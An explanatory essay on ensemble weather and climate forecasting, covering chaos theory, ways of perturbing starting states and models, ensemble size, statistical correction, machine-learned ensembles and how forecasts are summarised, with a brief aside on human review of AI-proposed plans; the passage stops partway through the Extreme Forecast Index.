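# Ensemble forecasting in weather and climate science, and whether AI plans could be reviewed the same way

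## What is an ensemble forecast, and what problem does it solve?

An ensemble forecast is a set of weather or climate model runs of the same situation that differ in their starting state, the model itself, or both. Each run is called a member. Meteorologists treat the set as a sample of what might happen, so if 10 of 50 members produce a gale on a stretch of coast, the raw forecast probability of a gale there is 20 per cent. Spread is how much the members differ from one another, usually measured by their standard deviation. Lead time is the time between when a forecast is issued and when it applies. Weather services have run ensembles routinely since the 1990s, and climate scientists use them for projections over decades.

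The storm that crossed north-west France and southern England on the night of 15 to 16 October 1987 illustrates why one forecast run is not enough. *Reanalysis and Reforecast of Three Major European Storms of the 20th Century* (Jung, Klinker and Uppala, 2003) puts its strongest gusts above 50 metres per second and the deaths in the two countries at 20. According to the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, gusts in south-east England reached 80 miles per hour for three to four consecutive hours. On Sunday 11 October, forecasters' models already showed a storm over the region late on Thursday the 15th, and the runs of the next few days stayed fairly consistent. But the short-range runs, made when people would have had to act, gave little guidance on the storm's track, location or strength.

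Sixteen years after the storm of October 1987, Jung and colleagues at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran a much better model on the 1987 observations. A single high-resolution run from noon on 15 October still underestimated the storm's severity. Twelve hours into the run, the forecast pressure over southern England and north-west France was about 970 hectopascals, while the true figure was about 960. They also ran a 51-member ensemble and calculated the probability of gusts above 29 metres per second, force 11 on the Beaufort scale, from the share of members that had them. For the twelve hours up to midnight, the probability reached 50 per cent over north-west France at lead times of 36 and 60 hours, and was about 10 per cent in the Channel at 84 and 108 hours. For the twelve hours after midnight, the high probabilities were over the regions that the storm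 hit hardest, at lead times of 24, 48 and 72 hours.

An ensemble forecast is more informative than a warning of low confidence because its runs show what else could happen, with a place, a time and a rough frequency. In the late 1980s, many researchers hoped for roughly that kind of warning. The Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes had said that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the forecast skill", and much of the work went into predicting whether the day's single forecast would be a good one. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, uses the 1987 storm to show how little this would have helped. A forecast of a fairly quiet day, with a note that its error may be large, tells the reader that something else may happen, but not that it could be a storm with hurricane-force gusts.

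The reforecast makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Jung and colleagues note that they could not test for false alarms, because they chose three storms that had all happened. The single runs that started between 12 and 14 October also produced a major storm in the area, so in this case the ensemble mostly added an estimate of how likely the storm was.

### How small errors grow

The reason that one run can fail so badly, even with a good model, goes back to Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a layer of fluid that is warmer below than above and cut its equations of motion down to three:

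X′ = −σX + σY

Y′ = −XZ + rX − Y

Z′ = XY − bZ

The dash stands for the rate of change over time. X is the strength of the overturning motion, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. The equations contain no randomness. He started the calculation slightly away from the state of rest. For about 1,650 time steps, the motion oscillated around a steady state, and the oscillations slowly grew. After that, the fluid kept reversing its direction of circulation, with no regularity that Lorenz could see in the intervals between reversals.

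He also proved, more generally, that in systems of this kind a motion that never repeats is unstable once it is free of transient effects, meaning that two states that differ imperceptibly may later differ a great deal. Since any real observation contains some error, he concluded that an acceptable forecast of the exact state in the distant future "may well be impossible".

Lorenz noticed that each peak of Z almost determines the next one, and he idealised the relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1 that makes the growth of a small difference easy to follow by hand. The rule doubles a number below one half. If the number is above one half, the rule doubles it and subtracts the result from 2. If one sequence starts at 0.200 and another at 0.201, they reach 0.400 and 0.392 after three steps, 0.800 and 0.864 after six, and 0.400 and 0.912 after nine. The gap doubles at every step, growing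 from 0.001 to 0.512, which is about as large as the numbers in the sequences.

Because errors double, even a large improvement in measurement extends a forecast by relatively little. If the starting error is ε and doubles every T days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches E, then the forecast lasts T × log₂(E/ε) days. Halving ε adds T days, whatever the range was before. An observing system a thousand times as accurate adds about ten doubling times, or about 30 days if errors double every three days, the figure Lorenz gave in 1972 for errors in the position and strength of cyclones. Under this formula the range has no upper limit, since a small enough starting error would allow a forecast of any length.

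### A ceiling, and why it is only an average

Lorenz came to doubt even that. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the argument of his 1969 paper. Unlike the three equations of 1963, the atmosphere has both small and large scales, and errors grow faster at the smaller ones. Errors in individual clouds double sooner than those in cyclones, and errors in the eddies inside clouds double sooner still. Because the equations of fluid motion couple all these scales, an error in the eddies spreads to larger scales.

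Palmer illustrates the effect with a model that forecasts cyclones seven days ahead from perfect observations, so its only error comes from the size of its grid boxes, inside which it treats the air as uniform. After the boxes are halved in size, the remaining error is at a smaller scale. If errors there double twice as fast, the forecast range grows by 3.5 days instead of another seven, and the next halving adds 1.75 days. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which approaches but never exceeds 14 days, however many times forecasters halve the boxes. Lorenz wrote that the range "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

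Palmer, Döring and Seregin, in *The real butterfly effect* (2014), call it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, behave like this. Their evidence, from idealised simulations and operational forecasts, concerns disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales at which viscosity damps motion. Pielke, Shen and Zeng, in *Butterfly effects* (2024), object that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because molecular friction damps out the flap at so small a scale. They may well be right, but the problem for forecasters would remain, because forecast errors at the scale of clouds are far larger than a butterfly.

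An experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig, described in Palmer's 2024 article, gives the idea some support. They divided a realistic starting error by 1,000 and tracked how pairs of forecasts diverged. In physics-based models, the tiny errors grew very fast at first, and faster on a fine grid than on a coarse one. In Pangu, a weather model that had learned from past data, they hardly grew at all. Palmer's explanation is that errors at the smallest scales are already near their maximum in any real analysis of the weather, so the training data contain no examples of their growth. One model of that generation is not enough to judge machine learning as a whole, but the experiment does show that a model can forecast well on ordinary days and still get the growth of small errors wrong.

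The two-week limit came from experiments with atmospheric models in the 1960s. An Encyclopedia.pub entry traces it to an error doubling time of five days, and another entry there reports that later model studies have challenged the number. For a forecaster, the exact limit matters less than the fact that it is an average, which Palmer's 2018 history stresses. When ECMWF began to use computer time for ensembles, critics argued that medium-range forecasts fell inside the limit, so the money should go into the best possible single run, and that the occasional disastrous forecasts would eventually disappear.

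Palmer's reply uses one line of calculus. Write the model as dX/dt = F(X), where X now stands for the whole state. A small error δX then grows as

d(δX)/dt = (dF/dX) δX

If F is nonlinear, the matrix dF/dX depends on X, so the growth of the error depends on the state of the atmosphere that day. In Lorenz's three-variable system, for example, X, Y and Z all appear in the matrix. Palmer draws a small ring of starting states at different places on the system's path. The ring travels round without growing from one place, and bends into a banana shape from another. From a third, almost midway between the two directions of circulation, it scatters over both, and nobody can say which way the fluid will turn. A finer grid does not help on days when the atmosphere is in a state like the third, and may make the problem worse, because the model then resolves more of the instability that makes errors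 grow.

A forecast system can be good out to ten days on average and still sometimes fail within one or two. After a few such failures, users start to wonder whether to trust the system at all. An ensemble can show beforehand whether the atmosphere is in a predictable state, because its member forecasts stay close together when it is and spread apart when it is not.

### From the equation for probability to the set of runs

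Running the model many times was not the first idea. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed to forecast the probability distribution directly. The exact tool for this is the Liouville equation. If the state x moves according to dx/dt = F(x), the probability density p obeys

∂p/∂t = −∇·(pF)

Probability here behaves like a fluid that flows through the space of possible states and is neither created nor destroyed. Although the equation is linear in p, the state space of a weather model is far too large to solve it on a grid. With ten values per variable, a grid for Lorenz's system needs only 10³ cells. But Buizza (2018), in *Introduction to the special issue on "25 years of ensemble forecasting"*, gives the number of variables in operational weather models as between a million and ten billion. Even a million variables would need 10 to the power of one million cells.

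Epstein tried to forecast only the mean and variance of each quantity. First, a model with a million variables has about 500 billion variances and covariances to calculate. Second, the equations do not close. Because Lorenz's second equation contains the product XZ, the future mean of Y depends on how X and Z vary together, which depends on averages of products of three variables, and so on. *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Källén and colleagues, 2013) attributes the approach's failure partly to this rising complexity.

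In 1974 Cecil Leith worked out the alternative, a Monte Carlo forecast, in which forecasters draw a handful of plausible starting states, run the model from each and count the results. Its great advantage is that the accuracy of the count does not depend on the number of variables. If the N members are independent and fair draws, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1−p)/N). With fifty members, an estimated risk of 10 per cent has a standard error of about four percentage points. This formula does not hold if the draws are not fair. When Tony Hollingsworth tried the method at ECMWF in 1979 with random disturbances, the model's own friction damped them out, and the members failed to separate. Forecasters later solved this by choosing disturbances that grow fast and by adding random terms to the model itself.

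The first ensemble in regular use produced monthly forecasts at the Met Office from November 1985, for customers such as utility companies. It consisted of seven runs started at successive 12-hour intervals. Averaging the runs would have reduced the typical error, but it would also have smoothed away the extremes that users needed to know about. Palmer and his colleagues therefore grouped the seven results into weather patterns and issued probabilities. Palmer believes this was the first real-time system of its kind. According to his later account in the collection by Barkmeijer and colleagues, the probabilities were not very reliable, partly because the model had strong biases.

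Monthly forecasters had always dealt in probabilities, so they adopted ensembles easily. Ensembles were not used for forecasts of a few days until the end of 1992, when the US national centre and ECMWF both started producing them. ECMWF produced its first ensemble on 24 November. Its ensembles had 33 members, ran three times a week and forecast up to ten days ahead. *30 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* dates the operational service to December and gives the grid spacing as roughly 210 kilometres.

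### Chaos is not the same as having no shortcut

An ensemble multiplies the computing a forecast needs, which raises the question of whether a faster method could replace the runs. The physicist Stephen Wolfram coined the term computational irreducibility for processes whose outcome no method can find faster than running them step by step. The motion of a planet alone with its star is reducible, because astronomers can work out its position a thousand years from now without computing the years between. Wolfram's standard examples of irreducible processes come from cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. For some of these rules, nobody has found a way to know the millionth row without computing the rows before it.

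Irreducibility is a different problem from chaos, though people often confuse the two. Chaos makes small errors grow, while irreducibility means there is no shortcut to working through every step. Lorenz's doubling rule is chaotic but has a shortcut, which follows from a formula in Lorenz's paper: the value after n steps is the distance from 2ⁿ times the starting value to the nearest even whole number. For a starting value of 0.201 and nine steps, 512 × 0.201 is 102.912, which is 0.912 from 102, as before. Anyone who knew the starting value exactly could calculate the millionth step directly. A cellular automaton's first row is known exactly, but finding a later row can still require computing every row before it.

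Weather forecasters seem to face both problems. Nobody has proved that the atmosphere is irreducible, but nobody has a formula that gives next Thursday's weather without simulating the days before it. An ensemble shows how far the error might spread, but it doesn't reduce the computation. Every member is a full run, so the reforecast of the 1987 storm took 51 runs for each starting time. The results are condensed only afterwards, when someone turns the 51 simulated storms into a map of percentages.

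Plan review, in which a person approves, changes or rejects a course of action that an AI system proposes, raises a similar difficulty. The reviewer cannot follow every way the plan might play out, and a single prediction may miss the outcome that matters. Could the system simulate the plan many times and report the range of results and how often each occurred, and when should the reviewer trust such a report?

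## How is an ensemble made?

Every forecast starts from an analysis, which is a weather service's best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Services make it by data assimilation, correcting a short forecast from the previous analysis towards the latest observations. The analysis always contains errors, and nobody knows what they are on a given day. To make an ensemble, forecasters need starting states that each differ from the analysis by a plausible error.

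The Met Office's monthly ensemble of 1985 used seven successive analyses. That doesn't work for larger ensembles. Palmer wanted at least 30 members, because smaller ensembles give poor estimates of the risk of extreme events. With one analysis every 12 hours, the oldest of the 30 would have been two weeks out of date.

Hollingsworth tried another simple method in 1979, adding random noise to the analysis, but the model damped the noise out. Realistic noise is fine-grained, because an analysis is least certain at scales smaller than the gaps between observations, and the models smoothed fine detail much more strongly than the real atmosphere does.

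A less diffusive model would not entirely solve this. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for the centre's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), gives the number of model variables as around a billion. Errors can therefore point in about a billion independent directions, and they grow quickly in only some of them. If 50 randomly disturbed forecasts stay close together, the weather may be predictable, or the disturbances may have missed the directions in which the real error is about to grow. A forecaster can't tell which, and may be confident in a forecast that turns out to be badly wrong.

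### Singular vectors

ECMWF's answer was to look for the errors that grow fastest. While an error δx is small, its growth between times t₀ and t₁ is roughly linear:

δx(t₁) = A δx(t₀)

The matrix A is the propagator, which comes from the model's equations linearised around that day's forecast. The square of the factor by which an error grows is

|Aδx|² / |δx|² = (δxᵀAᵀAδx) / (δxᵀδx)

This ratio is largest when δx is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue λ, and the error then grows by a factor of √λ. The eigenvectors of AᵀA are the singular vectors of A. The leading one grows fastest, and each later one grows fastest among the errors at right angles to all the earlier ones.

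Palmer started with the eigenvectors of A itself, which may seem a more natural choice, for two large-scale flow patterns over the Pacific and North America. Disturbances grew much more strongly in the pattern with the smaller leading eigenvalue, so for some weeks he believed his code had a bug.

An example with two variables shows how this can happen. Suppose that at each step

new u = 0.9u + 2v

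new v = 0.5v

The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, so a disturbance along either eigenvector shrinks at every step. But the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA is about 5.02, so some other disturbances grow at first. A disturbance of length 1, with u = 0.39 and v = 0.92, has length 2.24 after one step, 2.90 after two and 3.07 after three, before it starts to shrink. The two eigenvectors are only about 11 degrees apart, so a short disturbance can be made of two long components along them that nearly cancel. The components decay at different rates and stop cancelling, so the disturbance grows for a while. Palmer realised that the atmosphere behaves like this wherever the wind changes with height or from place to place.

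The leading singular vectors in ECMWF's early experiments were small-scale patterns that grew to the size of weather systems within two days. They therefore started at the scales where the analysis was most uncertain, but were not damped out as random noise had been.

A matrix with a billion rows is too large to write out, so ECMWF runs the linearised model forwards to multiply a disturbance by A, then runs a companion program called the adjoint backwards to multiply the result by Aᵀ. An iterative algorithm repeats these runs on a coarse grid to extract the leading singular vectors. ECMWF currently uses a growth period of 48 hours and takes the 50 leading vectors for each hemisphere outside the tropics, plus five for each of up to six tropical areas. Each ensemble member gets its own random mixture of these vectors.

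### The dispute over bred vectors

The US national centre made its first ensembles with a method called breeding, which Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay developed. They ran the model from the analysis and again from the analysis plus a random disturbance. After a while they took the difference between the two forecasts, shrank it to the size of the original disturbance, added it to the new analysis and kept repeating the cycle. The difference gradually loses all trace of the random start and becomes a pattern that has been growing in the recent weather.

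Breeding takes little computation and needs no adjoint, which no other operational centre had at the time. Its supporters also pointed out that singular vectors, unlike bred vectors, depend on how one measures the size of an error. A measure has to weigh a degree of temperature against a metre per second of wind, and different weights give different singular vectors.

Palmer regards the dependence as a strength. In his view, the right measure gives equal size to equally likely analysis errors, and several studies found that the total energy of a disturbance approximates this measure well. His main objection to breeding is that the shrinking step reduces the disturbance by the same factor at every scale, whereas real observations strongly reduce large-scale errors but barely reduce errors smaller than the gaps in the observing network. The errors left after data assimilation therefore have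 a different shape from those that were growing before it.

The choice between bred vectors and singular vectors depends on what the errors in a real analysis look like. In the two-variable example, breeding would settle on the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9, which shrinks at the next step, while the leading singular vector more than doubles. If today's analysis error is mostly left over from past growth, the bred vector is realistic and the singular vector overstates the likely error growth, but if the observations have removed most of that leftover error, the bred vector may understate it.

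Palmer's evidence is a 2017 comparison of ensemble forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale flow. The spread of ECMWF's ensemble closely matched its errors. The US and British ensembles, which did not use singular vectors, were underdispersive, meaning that their spread was too small for their errors. ECMWF's ensemble also became strongly underdispersive when its developers left out the singular vectors. Palmer, who helped to introduce the method, concedes that the comparison between centres does not prove that singular vectors were decisive. ECMWF also cites a test by Anna Trevisan and colleagues in a simplified model. In that test, small spread among members started from singular vectors was a reliable sign of small spread in a large random ensemble, while small spread from local Lyapunov vectors, close relatives of bred vectors,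 was much less reliable.

These results support using singular vectors to guard against overconfidence, but they do not show that singular vectors resemble the errors in a typical analysis. An ensemble built to favour fast-growing errors is not a fair random sample of analysis errors. ECMWF defends the method by arguing that nobody knows the true distribution of those errors well enough to draw a fair sample.

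### Many analyses instead of one

Making an analysis many times is a more direct way to find out how wrong it might be. ECMWF runs an ensemble of data assimilations with 50 members. Each member assimilates the same observations, but with random noise added to every value in proportion to the instrument's estimated error. Each member's short forecasts also include random changes to the model. The 50 analyses differ more where observations are sparse or inaccurate.

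ECMWF's experiments show that this procedure does not yet supply all the starting states an ensemble needs, as it would if it included every source of error at its true size. Since June 2010 the centre has added singular vectors to the differences between the analyses. The analyses sample errors that have grown in the past, while the singular vectors sample errors likely to dominate the forecast from about the second day. As the data assimilation improves, the singular-vector disturbances can be made smaller. ECMWF cut their size by 15 per cent in November 2024, when it refined the grid of its assimilation ensemble, according to *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025).

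### Errors in the model

ECMWF's first ensembles varied only the starting state, because their designers thought that most forecast error came from it. The spread among members was somewhat too small by day 7 in the mid-latitudes and far too small by day 3 in the tropics. Larger starting disturbances could have corrected the spread at day 7, but the members would then have differed too much in the first days. Palmer concluded that the ensemble was leaving out errors in the model, which act throughout the forecast.

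Much of that error comes from parametrisations, which are formulas for processes too small for the model's grid, such as clouds and turbulence. A parametrisation takes the average conditions in a grid box and estimates how fast the process is warming, moistening or slowing the air there. Two grid boxes with the same averages can contain different clouds, so the formula can at best be right on average.

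The Met Office was representing this uncertainty in its climate ensembles by giving each member different values for the constants in the formulas. Palmer objected because his own formula, for the drag that mountains exert on the air through waves, assumed the simplest linear theory of those waves. If that theory was wrong, no choice of constants would correct it, and an ensemble that varied only the constants would underestimate the uncertainty. His colleague Martin Miller worried that changing one formula alone would make their combined effect unrealistic, because the formulas for convection, condensation, radiation and turbulence have to balance in a box with a thunderstorm.

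Together they developed stochastically perturbed parametrisation tendencies (SPPT), which ECMWF introduced in 1998. It leaves the formulas alone and multiplies their combined result by a random factor:

dX/dt = D(X) + (1 + r) P(X)

D is the part of the motion that the grid resolves, P is the sum of all the parametrised effects, and r is a random number that varies smoothly across the map and over time. If the parametrised effects together warm a region by 2 degrees a day and r is 0.3, the member warms it by 2.6 degrees a day. The noise is largest where the parametrised effects are largest, which is plausible because their errors can also be largest there. With a refined version of this method, probability forecasts in the tropics became as good as previous forecasts made about four days closer to the event.

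SPPT also fails to conserve moisture and energy. When the formulas turn vapour into rain and r is 0.3, the scheme removes 30 per cent more vapour from the air but leaves the rain at the ground unchanged, so water disappears. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues, in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP in the IFS*, found that such gaps in the moisture and energy budgets were on average at least ten times as large as in an undisturbed forecast. SPPT also scales the whole heating profile up or down, so it cannot change the profile's shape, for example by moving the warming higher.

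On 12 November 2024 ECMWF replaced SPPT with stochastically perturbed parametrisations (SPP). The new scheme varies 27 uncertain elements inside the individual formulas, such as the roughness of mountains within a grid box and the temperature of the ocean's thin cool skin. The scientists who wrote the formulas chose these elements. Each has its own probability distribution and random pattern, which changes over distances of 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres and periods of 3 to 30 days. Because the changes happen inside the formulas, rain and vapour stay consistent with each other.

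SPP returns in one respect to the approach that Palmer called "quite preposterous", since it keeps the form of the equations. But his prediction of too little spread has not come true for SPP. The spread of upper-air variables outside the tropics fell by only 1 to 2 per cent, and the spread of wind 10 metres above the ground rose by about 25 per cent at a lead time of 48 hours. This doesn't refute his argument, because the developers repeatedly adjusted the 27 distributions until the total spread was right, and an ensemble can have the right total spread even if the causes of that spread are wrong.

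The increase near the ground was also too large. Haiden and colleagues report that some members started "giving rather extreme scenarios". Anyone who reads the members individually can't tell a storm that results from an exaggerated random term from one that the atmosphere might really produce. ECMWF modified SPP in its upgrade of 12 May 2026 to reduce the spread of 10-metre wind.

### How many members are enough?

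ECMWF's main ensemble grew from 32 disturbed members to 50, and its ensemble for forecasts up to 46 days ahead grew from 50 to 100 (Leutbecher, 2025). Each also has one undisturbed control member. Fifty members are plenty for many purposes. They give the spread of a bell-shaped distribution to within about 10 per cent, and they easily separate a 1 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, since an event with a true probability of 20 per cent would almost never be absent from all 50.

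The probability of a 1 per cent event is much harder to estimate. Even if the 50 members are fair draws from the true distribution, there is a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them contains the event, a 31 per cent chance that exactly one does, and a 9 per cent chance that two or more do. The raw forecast will usually give a risk of zero, sometimes 2 per cent and occasionally 4 per cent or more. It can never give 1 per cent, because each member counts for 2 per cent.

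| Members | Chance that no member has a 1% event | Standard error of the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 100 | 37% | 1.0 |
| 150 | 22% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.3 |

If none of 50 members shows the event, the true risk could still be almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If one member shows it, the risk could be anything from about 0.05 to 11 per cent. A forecaster therefore has no grounds for calling an event impossible when no member shows it, and little basis for telling whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in ten when only one does.

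Adding members reduces sampling error slowly. Estimating a 1 per cent risk with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points would take about 2,500 members. ECMWF's users can combine its 50 detailed members with the 100 coarser ones from the longer-range system, which gives 150 for the first 15 days. These standard errors measure only the chance variation that comes from using a limited number of members. If the model itself produces too few violent storms, adding members will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that bias.

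### Correction with past errors

The forecast for a grid box is not quite a forecast for the weather station inside it, which may stand in a valley that the model does not resolve. Weather services therefore apply post-processing, a statistical correction that they learn from past forecasts and observations. A widely used method is nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression. If m is the ensemble mean and s its standard deviation, the corrected forecast for a quantity y, such as temperature, is a normal distribution:

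y ~ N(a + b·m, c + d·s²)

The first expression is the mean, where a removes a constant bias and b corrects forecasts that are systematically too strong or too weak. The second is the variance, where c is the uncertainty present every day and d sets how much the forecast should rely on the day's spread. If the past data give d = 0, the spread contained no useful information. The method is called "nonhomogeneous" because the variance changes from day to day.

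In an invented example, an ensemble has a mean of 4 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and past errors gave a = 0.8, b = 0.95, c = 1 and d = 1.2. The corrected mean is 4.6 °C, and the corrected standard deviation is √(1 + 1.2 × 2.25), or about 1.9 °C. If the raw ensemble is also treated as a normal distribution, its probability of frost is 0.4 per cent, so fifty raw members would most likely contain no frost. The correction raises the probability to 0.8 per cent, even though it also raises the expected temperature.

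To estimate the four coefficients, a statistician needs past ensemble means and spreads, and the observations that followed, for the same kind of place and the same lead time. The statistician usually chooses the coefficients that make the observations most probable, or those that give the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the one value that occurred. The past forecasts should come from the current model, because each upgrade changes the errors. ECMWF produces such forecasts by running its current model on old weather. For the medium range, it makes 11-member reforecasts for every fourth day of the month in each of the past 20 years.

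That gives about 480 past cases for a three-month season. An event with a frequency of 1 per cent occurs in only about five of them, which is very little to learn from. The corrected forecast can still give a probability of 0.8 per cent, but only because that figure comes from the tail of an assumed normal curve. Assuming a normal curve is much safer for temperature than for rain, for which statisticians use other distributions.

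The regression also discards the members and leaves one curve for each place. Someone who wants to know whether two rivers will flood on the same day needs the members, so other methods correct each of them separately:

corrected member = a + b·(ensemble mean) + c·(member − ensemble mean)

Such a correction can make the spread too large. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (Roberts, 2026) shows this for artificial forecasts that are already perfectly reliable, meaning that their probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the best correction would leave them unchanged. But if the statistician has ten members and minimises the version of the CRPS that is meant to be fair to small ensembles, the spread ends up 24 per cent too large. With 100 members, the excess is 2 per cent. The fair version assumes that the members are independent,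 but the correction makes them all depend on the same mean. The score improves while the forecasts get worse, so a good score on the training data is not enough to show that a correction works.

### Ensembles learned from past weather

In the last few years, developers have also trained neural networks to replace the physics-based model. The networks learn from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather made by data assimilation, to predict each state from the ones before it. Developers trained the first such networks to minimise squared error. If a storm might hit either of two places, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error has a weak storm in both. These networks therefore produced blurry forecasts, and ensembles made from them had too little spread.

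ECMWF's learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, avoids this with a different training target, described in *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). The network receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, plus random noise in its inner layers, and predicts the state six hours ahead. During training, the developers run it at least twice from the same state with different noise. The loss, the number that training reduces, is a form of the CRPS. With two members, it is their average distance from what happened minus about half their distance from each other. The loss is high when the members agree on a wrong forecast, and also when they differ so much that they end up too far from what happened.

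Each training example contains only the one outcome that the atmosphere produced, so the network has to learn the spread of possible outcomes from many roughly similar situations that turned out differently. Strikingly, this works with only two members, the number the developers used at the finer resolution.

The developers had to modify the score because there were so few members. With the fair CRPS, if one of the two members is exactly right, the other can be anywhere without worsening the score, since its distance from the truth and its distance from the first member cancel. They therefore mixed in 5 per cent of the ordinary CRPS and called the result "almost fair". The problem that Roberts describes does not arise here, because the members exchange no information.

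The developers first train the network with 300,000 updates on single six-hour steps from 1979 to 2017. They then train it on forecasts of up to 72 hours, in which each step starts from the network's previous prediction, and finally adjust it on ECMWF's recent operational analyses. To make a forecast, they give each member a different random seed and repeat the six-hour step up to day 15.

Diffusion models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, produce their members by removing noise. In training, the developers add noise to the real next state of the atmosphere, and the network learns to remove it, given the preceding weather. To forecast, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it until a plausible weather map remains. Different initial noise gives a different member. According to Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*,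 GenCast runs its network 39 times for each 12-hour step, or 1,170 times for one 15-day member. AIFS ENS needs 60 runs, although the networks differ, so the ratio is not an exact comparison of computing requirements.

Yang and colleagues trained a copy of GenCast that needs only one run per step, using both GenCast's own forecasts and the weather that followed. The copy roughly matched the original, while two earlier compression methods produced ensembles with too little spread. Their global test covered only 12 starting dates, so this is early evidence. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that CRPS training also gave more accurate forecasts than diffusion in ECMWF's tests, and that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have adopted CRPS training for newer models.

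ECMWF has run AIFS ENS operationally since 2025, alongside its physics-based ensemble. Both have 50 disturbed members and a control, but AIFS ENS uses a grid of about 31 kilometres and the physics-based ensemble uses one of about 9 kilometres. The first version of AIFS ENS took its starting states, including the singular vectors, from the physics-based ensemble. Its spread was too large for many upper-air variables. Lang and Magnusson suspect that the disturbances were the cause, because ECMWF had set their size for a model with larger errors.

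Version 2 replaced version 1 on 12 May 2026. It is trained with a new loss calculated at several spatial scales, and ECMWF lists its starting state as the undisturbed analysis from the physics-based system. If all 51 members start from that same analysis, the spread between them now comes entirely from the learned noise.

The learned ensemble still depends on the physics-based system for its analysis. ECMWF changed that analysis on the same day in May 2026, and in tests the old AIFS made surface temperature errors up to 20 per cent larger when it started from the new one. ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) explains that the developers had to retrain the network on several months of trial analyses from the new system. Retraining removed the problem nearly everywhere except the Arctic, where they had few winter examples.

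## How are many runs condensed into a report, and do readers decide better with it?

People deciding whether to close a road are unlikely to read 51 separate forecasts. In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told a meeting of atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm track did not help him, and asked for "less data and more decision-level information". *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a psychology dissertation (LeClerc, 2014), opens with his complaint. Weather services do condense the ensemble members into a map, a graph or a percentage. Each method leaves out some of the information in the members, and how much that matters depends on what the reader has to decide.

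### Averages and clusters

The simplest summary is the ensemble mean, the average of all the members. Suppose that 30 members take a storm 100 kilometres north of a city and 20 take it 100 kilometres south. The mean track passes

(30 × 100 − 20 × 100) / 50 = 20 km

north of the city. The map shows something close to a direct hit, which no member predicts.

Forecasters still have a good reason to use the mean. If X is the quantity to forecast and a is the single value that the forecaster gives, then

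expected (X − a)² = variance of X + (mean of X − a)²

This is smallest when a is the mean. In the example, the mean track misses by 80 kilometres if the storm goes north and by 120 if it goes south, so its root-mean-square error is 98 kilometres. A forecaster who picks the northern track is exactly right 60 per cent of the time and 200 kilometres out otherwise, so the root-mean-square error is 126 kilometres. The ranking reverses if the measure is the average miss, which is 96 kilometres for the mean track and 80 for the northern one.

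In *We meteorologists cannot escape probabilities!* (2014), Anders Persson, who worked at ECMWF when it launched its ensemble, defends the ensemble mean. He recalls that colleagues disliked it because it is not a physically possible state of the atmosphere. He agrees that it isn't, but considers this irrelevant because someone who wants a single forecast wants the most accurate one. The mean also changes less from one day's forecast to the next than a single run does, and a dozen members are enough to calculate it fairly well. He adds that ensembles split into two distinct groups much less often than people had expected.

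He is probably right about most days. But the city in the example has to decide whether to prepare for a direct hit, and the mean track is a poor guide to that decision even if it scores well over a season.

Clustering avoids the problem by averaging only members that resemble one another. Persson describes a limit of six clusters, few enough for a forecaster to connect each with a weather pattern. In the example, two clusters would give the city the probabilities it needs, 60 per cent for a northern storm and 40 per cent for a southern one.

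To cluster ensemble members, someone must choose which variable to compare, over which region and on which day. Members with similar air pressure over western Europe can have different rainfall in one valley, and averaging members grouped by pressure hides that difference. If a single member contains an unusual storm, that member usually ends up in the nearest large cluster, and the storm almost disappears from the cluster's average.

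### Counts, bands and indices

A threshold probability is the share of ensemble members beyond some limit, such as 30 millimetres of rain. It is the same whether those members forecast 31 millimetres or 90, so a reader whose drains can cope with 40 learns little from it.

For tropical storms, forecasters often publish a strike probability, which is the share of members whose storm centre passes within a set distance of a place during a set period. In the example above, the same 50 tracks give the city a strike probability of zero if the distance is 80 kilometres and 100 per cent if it is 120. The strike probability does not account for the storm's strength or size.

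A plume graph shows the forecast for one place over time. For each day it gives the median and a set of bands, such as those containing the middle half and the middle 80 per cent of the members. The members at the top of a band may change from day to day, so there may be no run that follows the upper edge. Suppose the upper edge is at 20 millimetres of rain on each of seven days, with 10 per cent of members (five out of 50) above it each day. A reservoir manager might add these up and prepare for a 10 per cent chance of 140 millimetres in the week. That is correct if the same five members are the wettest every day, but the plume would look the same if five different members were the wettest each day, and then the chance might be close to zero.

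Fixed thresholds have another drawback, which is that 60 millimetres of rain in a day is routine in some places and a disaster in others. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* recommends the Extreme Forecast Index for this. The index compares the members with the model climate, which is the distribution of values in ECMWF's reforecasts for the same place and time of year. The formula is

EFI = (2/π) ∫₀¹ [p − F(p)] / √(p(1 − p)) dp

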